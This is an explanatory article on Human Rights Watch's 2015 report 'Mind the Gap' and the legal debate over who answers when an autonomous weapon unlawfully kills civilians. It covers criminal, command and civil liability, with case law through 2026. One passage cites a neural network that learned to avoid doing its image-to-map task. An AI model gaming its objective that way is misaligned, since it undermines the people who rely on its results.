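# Human Rights Watch's 2015 report "Mind the Gap" and the accountability gap for autonomous weapons

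## Before April 2015: the accountability question and the report that took it up

In 2015, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Mind the Gap*, a 38-page legal report on weapons that would choose and attack their own targets. *Mind the Gap* argues that if such a weapon killed civilians unlawfully, the people and companies behind it would mostly escape both punishment and lawsuits. It concludes that states should ban these weapons by treaty before anyone deploys them.

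In a hypothetical case, an army sends an autonomous weapon to strike military vehicles on a road. Once launched, the weapon selects its targets without human approval. It attacks a minibus and kills six civilians. The operator who launched it, the commander who ordered the mission, the programmers and the manufacturer neither intended nor foresaw this. The accountability question is who, if anyone, can be held responsible for the deaths.

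### Where the worry came from

The idea of a responsibility gap began in writing about civilian machines. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias held that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer hands control of a device to its operator through the operating manual, which lists what the device will do. If the device does what the manual lists, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is. This division fails for a learning machine, because nobody can write down in advance what it will learn. In the paper's examples, an adaptive lift system leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost, and a robot pet learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, then injures a small child. Matthias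 argued that it would be unjust to blame the makers, because they could not have predicted either event.

The paper mentions missile targeting systems only once, in a list. Matthias also thought that giving up learning machines was not a realistic option, so morals and law would have to adapt. That is nearly the opposite of what Human Rights Watch later concluded about weapons. He pointed out that societies already live with accidents that are nobody's fault and spread the cost through taxes and insurance. Someone could see the minibus the same way, as a terrible accident for which the public pays and nobody is guilty. Much of *Mind the Gap* argues against that view.

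In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the question to war. He started from the moral premise that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argued that killing people without meeting that condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. He then considered each candidate for that responsibility.

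The programmer is to blame if the programming was negligent. But if the makers warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. Also, the more a machine learns from experience, the less its choices reflect its original programming. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home.

Sparrow accepts that a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an artillery officer answers for shells that land in the wrong place. He doesn't extend this to a machine that chooses its own targets, because the commander would then take the blame for decisions he or she did not control.

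The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, but it could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain like child soldiers for the foreseeable future, too independent for their commanders to control and not developed enough to be blamed.

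Less of Sparrow's argument carries over to the minibus case than one might expect. In his example, an aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own, perhaps to avenge other robots. He allows that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes this the typical case. A drone that mistakes a minibus for an army truck also seems closer to a stray shell than to that aircraft, and Sparrow holds the commander responsible for a stray shell. Anyone who wants to find an accountability gap in the minibus case therefore needs a further argument. Human Rights Watch looked for one in the law, and cites Sparrow only on the narrower point that a machine cannot be punished.

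Human Rights Watch had first raised the accountability question in November 2012, in *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report also written with the Harvard clinic. The report focused mainly on whether a machine could tell soldiers from civilians and judge whether an attack's expected civilian harm outweighed its military advantage. It discussed accountability only briefly, but the phrase "accountability gap" was already in use, as was the list of who might be held responsible (commander, programmer, manufacturer). Many experts at the time expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years.

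Five months later, Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, discussed the question in seven paragraphs of a report to the Human Rights Council. He added the subordinates who deploy the weapon and the political leaders above them to the usual candidates for responsibility. He doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to be criminally liable, or that any single person at a manufacturer would understand how all the components interact. He also wrote that victims would have to sue from abroad, often without money.

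He concluded that if every candidate proved unsuitable, there would be a "responsibility vacuum", and a weapon that makes responsibility impossible should count as unlawful. He then listed ways of avoiding the vacuum. States could assign responsibility before deploying a weapon, or record every lethal use and review the footage afterwards. They could also divide responsibility among several people, change the rules on commanders' liability, or put more weight on the responsibility of the state itself. He asked for a moratorium. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the British disarmament group Article 36, reports that 24 states took part in the Council's discussion and welcomed his call for further talks.

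*Mind the Gap* contains no discussion of assigning responsibility in advance, which is a pity, since for the minibus it looks like the most obvious remedy. (Sparrow's complaint would still apply: the officer who signed for the weapon might go to prison for something he or she could not control.)

### The 2015 report and its subject

Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, was both a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's arms division and a senior clinical instructor at Harvard. Two students at the clinic, Avery Halfon and Dean Rosenberg, contributed significantly to the research and writing. The report is entirely legal analysis, and its 111 footnotes mostly cite treaties, tribunal judgments, American case law and academic articles. It involved no fieldwork, and there was no incident to investigate.

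Human Rights Watch released the report on 9 April 2015, four days before a UN meeting in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's members had held their first expert talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Harvard Law School (2015) reported that Docherty addressed the delegates on 16 April. Human Rights Watch was also coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the time, so the report was a lobbying document as well as legal research.

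Human Rights Watch defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would "select and engage targets without meaningful human control". The definition draws on a common classification of robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it chooses targets and attacks them without any human input.

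The report's term covers out-of-the-loop weapons and also supervised weapons whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. It would presumably include weapons whose supervisor watches forty at once and has two seconds to cancel each strike. Including such weapons is sensible, because otherwise an army could escape the definition by seating someone in front of a screen.

Docherty gives no general answer to how much control counts as "meaningful". The closest she comes to a test is in the chapter on criminal law, where she says that a weapon falls outside the category if an operator exercises oversight, effective review and a veto over its specific targets. If an operator had seen the minibus on a screen, had time to call off the strike and let it go ahead, that operator would be an obvious person to prosecute, but the weapon would not be the kind the report is about. The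 accountability gap concerns the cases that remain after the definition excludes ones like this.

Human Rights Watch said in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. There were precursors, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which respond automatically to incoming munitions. *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026) reported that by November 2026 both sides in Ukraine were using many drones and increasingly flying them with AI. According to *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, Ukraine hit supply routes at Mariupol in June 2026 with Hornet drones that locked on to targets and struck without human intervention. Locking on to a target is not quite the same as choosing one, so whether the Hornet meets the 2015 definition depends on how much its users had decided beforehand, but the minibus case is no longer far-fetched.

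### What would count as accountability

Whether there is a gap depends on what counts as accountability, and Human Rights Watch sets a demanding standard. It requires accountability to be *personal*, meaning that it falls on a particular human being or company and not on the state. It also requires accountability to serve two purposes that money alone does not.

One is deterrence, and Docherty takes her account of it from Dinah Shelton, a scholar of human rights remedies who also reviewed the report. In this account, people weigh the likely consequences of breaking the law against the benefits, and they offend less when the consequences are more certain. They therefore need to know beforehand that they may have to answer for what they do.

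The other is retribution. Punishment affirms the victim's rights, which a wrongful killing treats as unimportant. Convicting particular people also keeps the blame off everyone else. Docherty quotes the judge Antonio Cassese, who observed that trials had established that not all Germans were responsible for the Holocaust. When no particular person is guilty, survivors may blame a whole people, which makes revenge more likely and reconciliation harder.

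Compensation comes third, though Docherty says it is not strictly a goal of accountability. It helps victims rebuild their lives and restores some moral balance, but it cannot replace the other two. By this standard, an accountability gap would remain even if a fund paid the families of the six passengers generously and promptly.

Deterrence seems to me a weaker reason than retribution for insisting on *personal* liability. Nobody chose to kill the people in the minibus, so there was no such choice for the threat of punishment to prevent. The threat could have made someone test the weapon more thoroughly or keep it off a road that civilians use. But large enough damages against the army or the manufacturer might have the same effect, and Docherty grants that civil liability deters to some degree and that holding a state responsible may change its conduct. Because damages don't condemn anyone,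 the case for punishing an individual rests mostly on retribution, and readers who give retribution little weight will find the accountability gap smaller.

Human Rights Watch also says that international law requires personal accountability, on two main grounds. The first is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, and its Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute "grave breaches", or war crimes. Docherty's examples are wilfully targeting civilians and launching an attack knowing it would be disproportionate.

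Both examples include a state of mind, and in the minibus case nobody had it. If no person committed a grave breach, it is hard to see whom these treaties oblige the state to prosecute. Docherty uses the term "criminal act" for conduct that would be a crime if someone did it with intent, and a weapon can commit criminal acts in this sense. But the treaty duty to prosecute war criminals concerns crimes, so it does not show that someone must be criminally responsible for every unlawful death.

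The second ground, the right to a remedy, fits the minibus case better. Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ensure an effective remedy for anyone whose rights they violate, and the Covenant protects people from arbitrary deprivation of life. As Docherty quotes it, the article does not depend on intent. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the Covenant, reads it as requiring states to investigate alleged violations and to bring the perpetrators of certain kinds of violations to justice. A failure to investigate can itself be a breach. Docherty also cites principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, under which states should punish individuals found guilty of serious violations and enforce civil judgments against private parties.

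But the forms of remedy listed in Docherty's footnote are restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition, and a government could provide most of these without naming a culprit. The families of the six passengers have a strong legal claim to an investigation and to redress. Their claim that a particular person must bear the guilt, even if nobody committed a crime, rests more on the moral purposes of punishment than on the treaties.

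Docherty writes that responsibility for the unlawful acts of these weapons could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used them, then sets the subject aside to concentrate on individuals and companies. This is a large concession, though she makes it only in passing. If the strike on the minibus was unlawful, then by her own account the country that sent the weapon could be held responsible under international law. The subtitle refers to "the lack of accountability" without qualification, and in announcing the report Human Rights Watch (2015) quoted Docherty as saying that "no accountability means no deterrence of future crimes". But she sets out to prove only that no *person or company* would answer for the deaths.

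Docherty cares about the narrower claim because the Nuremberg Tribunal, which she quotes, held that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that only the punishment of individuals can enforce the law. Two years earlier, Heyns had suggested that autonomous weapons might call for more emphasis on the state and less on the individual. That would do little for the six families unless they could make the state pay, and Docherty is pessimistic about that in her chapter on civil suits.

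## April 2015: why the report says criminal law fails, and what critics answer

A crime has two elements, a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. In the minibus case, the act is clear because an unlawful attack killed six civilians. In its criminal-law chapter, *Mind the Gap* examines whether anyone also had the guilty state of mind. The chapter draws mainly on the law of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and on the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC).

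Almost nobody expects a court to try the machine. Docherty gives three reasons why it could not: a machine has no intentions, international courts try only "natural persons", meaning human beings, and, as Sparrow had already argued, nobody can punish a machine. Her critics agree. She considers the situation new because, until now, a human being whom a court could try has always chosen the target.

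### The person who launched the weapon

Direct responsibility covers anyone who commits, plans or orders a crime. Docherty holds that the operator or commander would be directly responsible only if he or she deployed the weapon intending a crime, such as killing civilians. She reaches this conclusion whether she treats the weapon as a soldier or as a tool. If it is like a soldier, the commander never ordered it to attack the minibus, and if it is like a tool, the operator did not foresee that it would hit civilians. In both cases the human only deployed the weapon, and a court would have to find that he or she did so intending to attack indiscriminately.

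The law is slightly broader than this. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person also intends a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC judges who tried the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga took that to mean virtual certainty. Carrie McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, describes officers whom a court could probably convict although they did not set out to kill civilians. One sends a weapon into a crowded district knowing that it cannot reliably tell who is fighting. Another keeps using a weapon after learning that a programming error makes it fire indiscriminately. Docherty mentions knowledge as an alternative to intent at the start of the chapter, which allows for such cases, but her later "only if" leaves them out.

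She also sees a problem of proof, because even if someone did plan a crime, the operator and the programmers could blame each other. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that a deliberate order to kill civilians would almost certainly leave a trace in the machine's system. This seems right for deliberate crimes, and it would give investigators a record that a rifle does not keep.

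*Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by the retired US Air Force general Charles Dunlap, is a direct reply to Human Rights Watch. Dunlap focuses on the decision to launch the weapon rather than on the strike. He says a commander must have "a reasonable understanding" of the weapon and how it will work in the particular situation (quoted in Overcash, *Who's to Blame*). For Dunlap, deploying a weapon that one expects to attack unforeseeably is already a punishable breach. On this view, a commander who sent a weapon onto a road that civilians used, without being able to vouch for its behaviour, could be punished even if nobody had foreseen the attack on the minibus.

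The lawyer Tim McFarland, whom McDougall quotes alongside Dunlap, presents the same argument as a dilemma. Attackers must take precautions to ensure that they hit only lawful targets. If nobody could take those precautions, the launch was illegal. If somebody did take them, that person exercised control over the weapon and can be held responsible for it.

Human Rights Watch stood by its call for a ban in *Making the Case*, a 49-page rebuttal of its critics published in December 2016. McDougall does not share its conclusion about accountability and a ban, but she gives a good reason to doubt Dunlap's conclusion too. She imagines a weapon that has passed its legal review and extensive testing, and an officer who takes every required precaution. The weapon then does something that nobody predicted, and civilians die before anyone can stop it. No testing is exhaustive, and she thinks the law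 would tolerate some errors in cases that human soldiers also find hard. She points out that software already exploits unexpected gaps in its instructions. For example, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a neural network to turn aerial images into street maps and back again, and it learned ways to avoid doing the task. If the strike on the minibus happened like this, the officer broke no rule by launching the weapon, so Dunlap cannot point to a breach that the law could punish.

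Even if the officer was careless, Dunlap's argument faces a further difficulty, because an unlawful launch is not automatically a war crime. Many violations of international humanitarian law are not crimes for which an individual can go to prison. The officer might still face consequences within the army. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, recommends military inquiries, non-criminal sanctions and changes to procedure, because none requires proof of criminal intent. A reprimand would at least be directed at a particular person, but it would hardly give the six families the public condemnation that Docherty thinks they deserve.

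An officer who knows that the weapon sometimes mistakes civilian vehicles for army trucks, but accepts the risk and launches it, is what lawyers call reckless. Recklessness falls between taking care and intending to kill civilians. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda accepted it as a sufficient state of mind for the relevant war crimes, but McDougall reads the Rome Statute as requiring more. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the statute the same way. If the weapon makes this mistake on one mission in fifty, the officer is far from virtually certain that civilians will die, and the ICC would probably have to acquit.

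*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), by Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines the state of mind required for unlawful attacks on civilians. According to the Asser Institute's summary of her article, even the lower standard of recklessness would often be impossible to establish, because working with an autonomous system changes what the people around it can know.

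The reckless officer is a better example of an accountability gap than the ones Docherty chose, because the officer is to blame, yet the court set up to try war crimes may be unable to convict. Her chapter on criminal law does not discuss recklessness, perhaps partly because the problem is not specific to autonomous weapons. The same rule would protect a gunner who took the same chance with an unreliable rocket.

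### Programmers and manufacturers

Docherty writes very little about the criminal liability of the people who built the weapon. In a footnote, she states that the same analysis applies to them as to operators and commanders. She adds in her summary that punishing them would usually be unreasonable, because they might neither intend nor foresee the killing, and that they might know less than the commander about the conditions in which the weapon would operate. She accepts that a company or person who designed a weapon specifically to kill civilians would probably be criminally liable.

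The analysis is not quite the same for developers. In a 2014 article with the same main title as the report, *Mind the Gap*, McFarland and McCormack asked whether developers could be guilty as accessories, that is, for helping someone else commit a war crime. As McDougall summarises the article, a prosecutor would face obstacles that do not arise with an operator. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and developers have usually finished their work before the conflict starts. Courts have not clearly accepted that a person can aid a crime before it happens. The prosecutor would also have to show that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime; knowing that it might occur would not be enough. McFarland and McCormack thought that states could amend the law on these points.

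McDougall doubts that amendments would be enough, because a person can be an accessory only to someone else's crime. If the officer who launched the weapon is innocent, there is no crime for the programmer to have assisted.

This is also a problem for Heller. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller says that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so there is no gap. But on Heller's own account the officer committed no war crime, so there was no crime for the programmer to aid. A prosecutor could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime *through* the innocent officer. McDougall accepts that argument for a programmer who deliberately set a weapon to attack civilians, but knowing about a flaw in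 its object recognition falls well short of that.

### Command responsibility

A superior can be guilty of a war crime without having ordered it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime that he or she knew about or had reason to know about. Since fully autonomous weapons would choose targets much as soldiers do, Docherty asks whether a commander could be liable for the weapon as if it were a subordinate. She finds four obstacles:

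- **No underlying crime.** The doctrine applies only if the subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot, because it has no guilty mind. This would be enough to end the prosecution. Docherty discusses the other obstacles in case a court were willing to overlook it.
- **No knowledge.** The commander would know about the attack on the minibus beforehand only if the weapon reported its target before firing. Otherwise the prosecutor must show that the commander had some warning. In the case of Pavle Strugar, a general convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik, the Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". In that of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, it held that a commander who has received no such information is not liable for negligently failing to look for it.
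- **No power to punish, and little to prevent.** Nobody can punish the weapon, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop. It may also be designed to carry on when it loses contact with its operator, which its supporters regard as an advantage.
- **No effective control.** In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the tribunal required a "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". Formal rank is not enough. A commander who cannot call the weapon back lacks that ability for as long as this lasts.

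On the obstacle about knowledge, Docherty asks whether an earlier strike on a civilian van by a weapon of the same model would put the commander on notice about that one machine or about every machine with the same programming. She also asks whether a case of mistaken identity would warn the commander that the weapon might misjudge how much civilian harm is acceptable. She leaves both questions open, but the first seems to favour the prosecution, because one machine's error is evidence about every copy of its software, while one soldier's crime reveals little about the next soldier. The Rome Statute also sets a lower standard than the cases she relies on. It covers a military commander who "should have known", so negligence can be enough.

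A more basic objection is that all four obstacles arise because Docherty puts the weapon in the soldier's place. If the weapon is just a weapon, the commander's subordinate is the human operator, who can commit crimes and go to prison for them. Heller reports that nearly all scholars, whether they support or oppose these weapons, already agree that command responsibility does not apply between a human and a machine. More than half of Docherty's chapter therefore argues against an approach that few people supported.

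When the human operator has committed a crime, the ordinary doctrine of command responsibility applies. Heller adds that prosecutors would not have to identify the culprit. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Naser Orić case that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control. This eases Docherty's worry about people blaming one another, at least where there was a crime.

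Docherty's obstacles matter more as a warning to people who want to reform the law. Peter Margulies, whose proposal McDougall discusses, would extend command responsibility to machines and require commanders to monitor them in real time, review their results often and limit how far and how long they operate. A commander who did all this could still be surprised, and McDougall does not think the doctrine would or should hold someone liable who had done nothing wrong. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), argues that command responsibility can already apply to a commander who deploys a weapon with serious, foreseeable targeting defects. He doesn't explain who would have committed the underlying crime. If the commander knew about the defects, it would be simpler to charge him or her as the perpetrator, as McDougall suggests.

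### Mistakes by soldiers and by machines

Docherty ends her chapter with what she calls the "accountability-free period", the time before a commander has any warning that the weapon commits unlawful acts. If a soldier commits a crime during such a period, the commander escapes liability but a court can still try the soldier, whereas if a weapon commits the criminal act, the court can try neither the weapon nor the commander. The weapon could go on to attack a second minibus and a third before any human had a duty to intervene.

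Heller answers that this comparison is unfair because it sets a soldier who committed a crime, and so had a guilty state of mind, against a weapon that made an error. The weapon should be compared with a soldier who makes an error, and that soldier also goes free. In Heller's example, a soldier fires on a Red Cross ambulance that he honestly believes is an enemy tank. No court could convict him of a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. Nor could a court convict a bombardier whose bombs the wind carries into a civilian area, or a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot if dozens of civilians arrive while the missile is in the air.

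So if a human gunner had mistaken the minibus for an army truck, the six families would probably have seen no conviction either. Heller cites an estimate that such misidentification caused half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan. For him, the important question is whether autonomous weapons would make more unpunishable errors than soldiers do, and he expects them eventually to make fewer.

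This largely defeats Docherty's contrast with the soldier. Soldiers also kill civilians deliberately, and a court can then try them, but a machine would not murder anyone out of anger or revenge, and a person who used it for murder would be guilty. Her point about repetition still holds. A tired gunner's mistake is limited to that gunner, while a fault in shared software could produce the same mistake in hundreds of weapons on the same day, before anyone has investigated the first.

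Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and says that in such cases nobody can or should be held criminally liable. Docherty agrees that it would be unjust to hold commanders liable for acts they could not prevent or punish because they genuinely did not know. Her complaint is that the weapon creates victims but leaves nobody to condemn. Such a blameless accident is an accountability gap if the term means that victims have nobody to condemn, but not if it means that a guilty person escapes. Under the first meaning, every war already has a great many gaps.

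### Weapons with a supervisor

Bo replied to Heller in the same journal in May 2025, with *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems). She grants that human targeting errors mostly go unpunished, but asks why that should be the standard. She argues that armies and courts often label as "mistakes" the predictable results of how armies select targets. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on human errors, and people and machines increasingly make their errors together.

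Bo's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source told +972 Magazine that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. If the target was a civilian, it is hard to say whether the human or the software made the mistake. Bo fears that no one could be held responsible in such a system, but also that the wrong person could be blamed. In aviation, pilots still tended to be blamed for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying.

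These cases show how much of Docherty's conclusion depends on her definition, which excludes weapons whose operator has a working veto. Such an operator is the person most likely to have known about the attack in advance, which helps explain why she rarely finds a commander with actual knowledge. The exclusion also suggests that such an operator would be easy to prosecute, but that is uncertain.

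The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes another of Bo's articles, about an operator who sees that a weapon set to attack tanks is instead targeting a bus full of civilians, and who could stop it but does nothing. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to *direct* an attack against civilians, and a person who merely fails to stop an attack has arguably not directed one. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for omissions seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. The parallel crime in Additional Protocol I is one of these, because it requires death or serious injury. An ICC prosecutor might do better to charge murder, since the judges in the Katanga case accepted that a person can commit murder by failing to act.

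Bo expects the law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise a weapon or who take risks with it that they could foresee. When she wrote her reply, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

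## April 2015: why the report says civil suits fail, and how the law has changed since

If the six families gave up on a prosecution and sued, they would not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind, because carelessness can be enough in a civil court. They could argue that the army was negligent to send the weapon down a road that civilians use, or that the manufacturer sold a weapon that cannot tell a minibus from an army truck. Human Rights Watch concludes that such suits would be "virtually impossible" to win, at least in the United States.

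Docherty studies mainly American law because American courts have a reputation for being unusually friendly to people who sue, and she infers that families who fail there would probably fail anywhere. She also chose it because American companies are among the leaders in autonomous technology, and a liability system that did not reach them would be of little use.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because most of the obstacles she finds come from the immunity of the government and its suppliers, and a country whose courts award smaller damages could still make it easier to sue the army. Her evidence from elsewhere is thin. It includes a Canadian case that protects policy decisions, a British statute that protects the armed forces, and a 2012 International Court of Justice judgment that upheld a state's immunity from civil suits even over serious violations of international law. She also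 mentions that in 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the families of British soldiers killed in Iraq sue their government, though not over decisions made in the heat of battle. She doesn't work through the case of a foreign civilian in any of these countries.

The cost of suing might stop the families before they reached any legal barrier. They probably live far from the court and would need both lawyers and software experts. The government could also refuse to release details of the weapon.

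### Suing the army

Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the US government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946 allows suits over many wrongs by federal employees, but three of its exceptions are obstacles to the families' claims.

The discretionary function exception covers policy choices, which could include choosing a weapon's design or deciding to use it in a particular place. The foreign country exception covers harm that occurs abroad, even if officials planned the operation in the United States. It barred a claim over an engineer's death in a take-off crash at an American airbase in Canada, and it would bar the families' claim too if the road was outside the United States. The third exception covers combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war.

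Docherty illustrates this last exception with *Koohi v. United States* (1992). On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried a computerised air defence system called Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both claims.

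The judges said they could hear claims for damages arising from war, even from enemy civilians. But they held that the combatant activities exception barred the claim against the government, even though Congress had never declared war. They added that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

The judges explained the exception by the purposes of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. One purpose is to make people more careful, but they said Congress did not want sailors to be cautious in battle. Another is to compensate innocent victims, but war produces so many that the judges saw little sense in compensating only those harmed by negligence. A third is to punish wrongdoers, and they doubted that many Americans would want to punish servicemen for harm done while defending themselves.

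Some of this reasoning doesn't fit the minibus case well, because a machine doesn't hesitate for fear of a lawsuit and nobody attacked the minibus to save their own life. But the exception applies to combat activity no matter how carelessly the military conducts it, so the six families would lose, as the airline passengers' relatives did.

### Suing the manufacturer

A private company has no sovereign immunity, but American courts have given military suppliers two defences that resemble it. One comes from Boyle v. United Technologies, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine pilot survived a helicopter crash at sea but drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. His father sued the manufacturer. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

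1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The last condition concerns only *known* dangers. If nobody at the company foresaw that the weapon might attack a minibus, the company had no warning to give and meets the condition, so the unpredictability that makes these weapons worrying also helps their manufacturers in court.

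Docherty notes that this defence fails if the military approved the company's design without scrutiny or bought a standard model. She expects this to matter little, because armies would almost certainly be closely involved in designing such complex weapons.

The other defence applies to war. In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people at whom force is directed in "authorized military action". Because the Navy owed the passengers no such duty, the makers of Aegis owed them none either.

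A year later, in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), a federal trial court in California extended the defence to a suit over American deaths. Six Marines had died in the Gulf War when a Maverick missile from an American aircraft hit their vehicle, and their families alleged that Hughes's missile had a manufacturing defect. The judge thought that fear of lawsuits would make manufacturers too slow and cautious in wartime. He conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, all the hardware used in the Gulf War had been made in peacetime.

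Docherty cites *Bentzlin* as an example of wartime immunity, but the judge also dismissed the suit on two alternative grounds. The first was that it raised "political questions", which courts leave to the president and Congress. He added that suits by injured civilians generally do not raise such questions, so this ground probably would not stop the six families. The second was that neither side could argue its case without military secrets, which would be a serious problem for the families.

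It decided a suit over another misidentification. In April 2003, a Patriot air defence missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, over Iraq. His widow alleged that the Patriot system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and that its manufacturer, Raytheon, knew this. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), a federal judge in Massachusetts accepted that she could make an initial case from public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. Those secrets included how the Patriot identified its targets. The six families would most need the same information about the weapon that attacked the minibus.

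### Proving that the weapon was defective

Even without immunity, the families would have to show that the product was defective. A *manufacturing* defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a steering wheel that seizes up. A victim does not always have to identify the exact fault. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect, because brakes do not normally fail without one.

Docherty argues that a civilian's death would not support the same inference. International humanitarian law permits some attacks on military targets that also kill civilians, so a weapon might kill civilians while working as its makers intended. Or the programmers might not have foreseen the situation, and the fault would then lie in the design.

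This argument is less persuasive when the weapon attacks a minibus with no military target near it, because that suggests something went wrong. But the fault probably would not be a manufacturing defect. Copies of a program are normally identical, so if one weapon mistakes minibuses for army trucks, the others are likely to do the same. The families would do better to argue that the design was defective.

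American courts have two main tests for a *design* defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Courts have found airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test, and few consumers have any expectations about autonomous weapons.

The risk-utility test weighs a product's dangers against its benefits. A court can also consider whether a safer alternative existed and whether the manufacturer gave adequate warnings. Human Rights Watch expects plaintiffs to struggle on each point. The manufacturer would count protecting its customer's soldiers as a benefit, whereas the law of war is concerned with unnecessary harm to civilians. The court would have few similar weapons to compare when looking for a safer alternative. A general warning would add nothing because everyone knows weapons can kill, and the manufacturer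 couldn't warn specifically about behaviour that nobody can predict. Judges might also prefer to hold the army responsible, as an expert buyer that set the specifications. They have refused to hold manufacturers liable for custom-built trains and factory equipment on similar grounds.

Docherty gives up on the alternative design too quickly. The families could propose the same weapon with a screen on which an operator must approve each target. The manufacturer would reply that this weapon would be slower and would be useless without a radio link. The court would have to decide whether the autonomous weapon's speed and ability to work without a link justified the danger of removing the operator, and it isn't obvious that the manufacturer would win.

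She also reports that courts appeared not to have applied the law on manufacturing defects to software, because software is not tangible. The wider idea that software is not a product has since become less accepted. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. Neither development was about weapons. The directive has no general exception for weapons, but it would help the six families only if European law governed their claim. It also does not remove a government's immunity.

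### *Hencely v. Fluor*

A 2026 case about a suicide bombing weakened contractors' wartime defence. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of the company Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In November 2016, he blew himself up on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

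The military had approved Nayeb's employment under a programme to hire Afghans, knowing that he had once been involved with the Taliban. But the Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Nayeb built the bomb with tools that Fluor had let him borrow, though he did not need them for his job, and Fluor had failed to escort him off the base after his shift. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the suit because the claims arose from combatant activities under military command. The appeals court considered it irrelevant whether Fluor had disobeyed the military's instructions.

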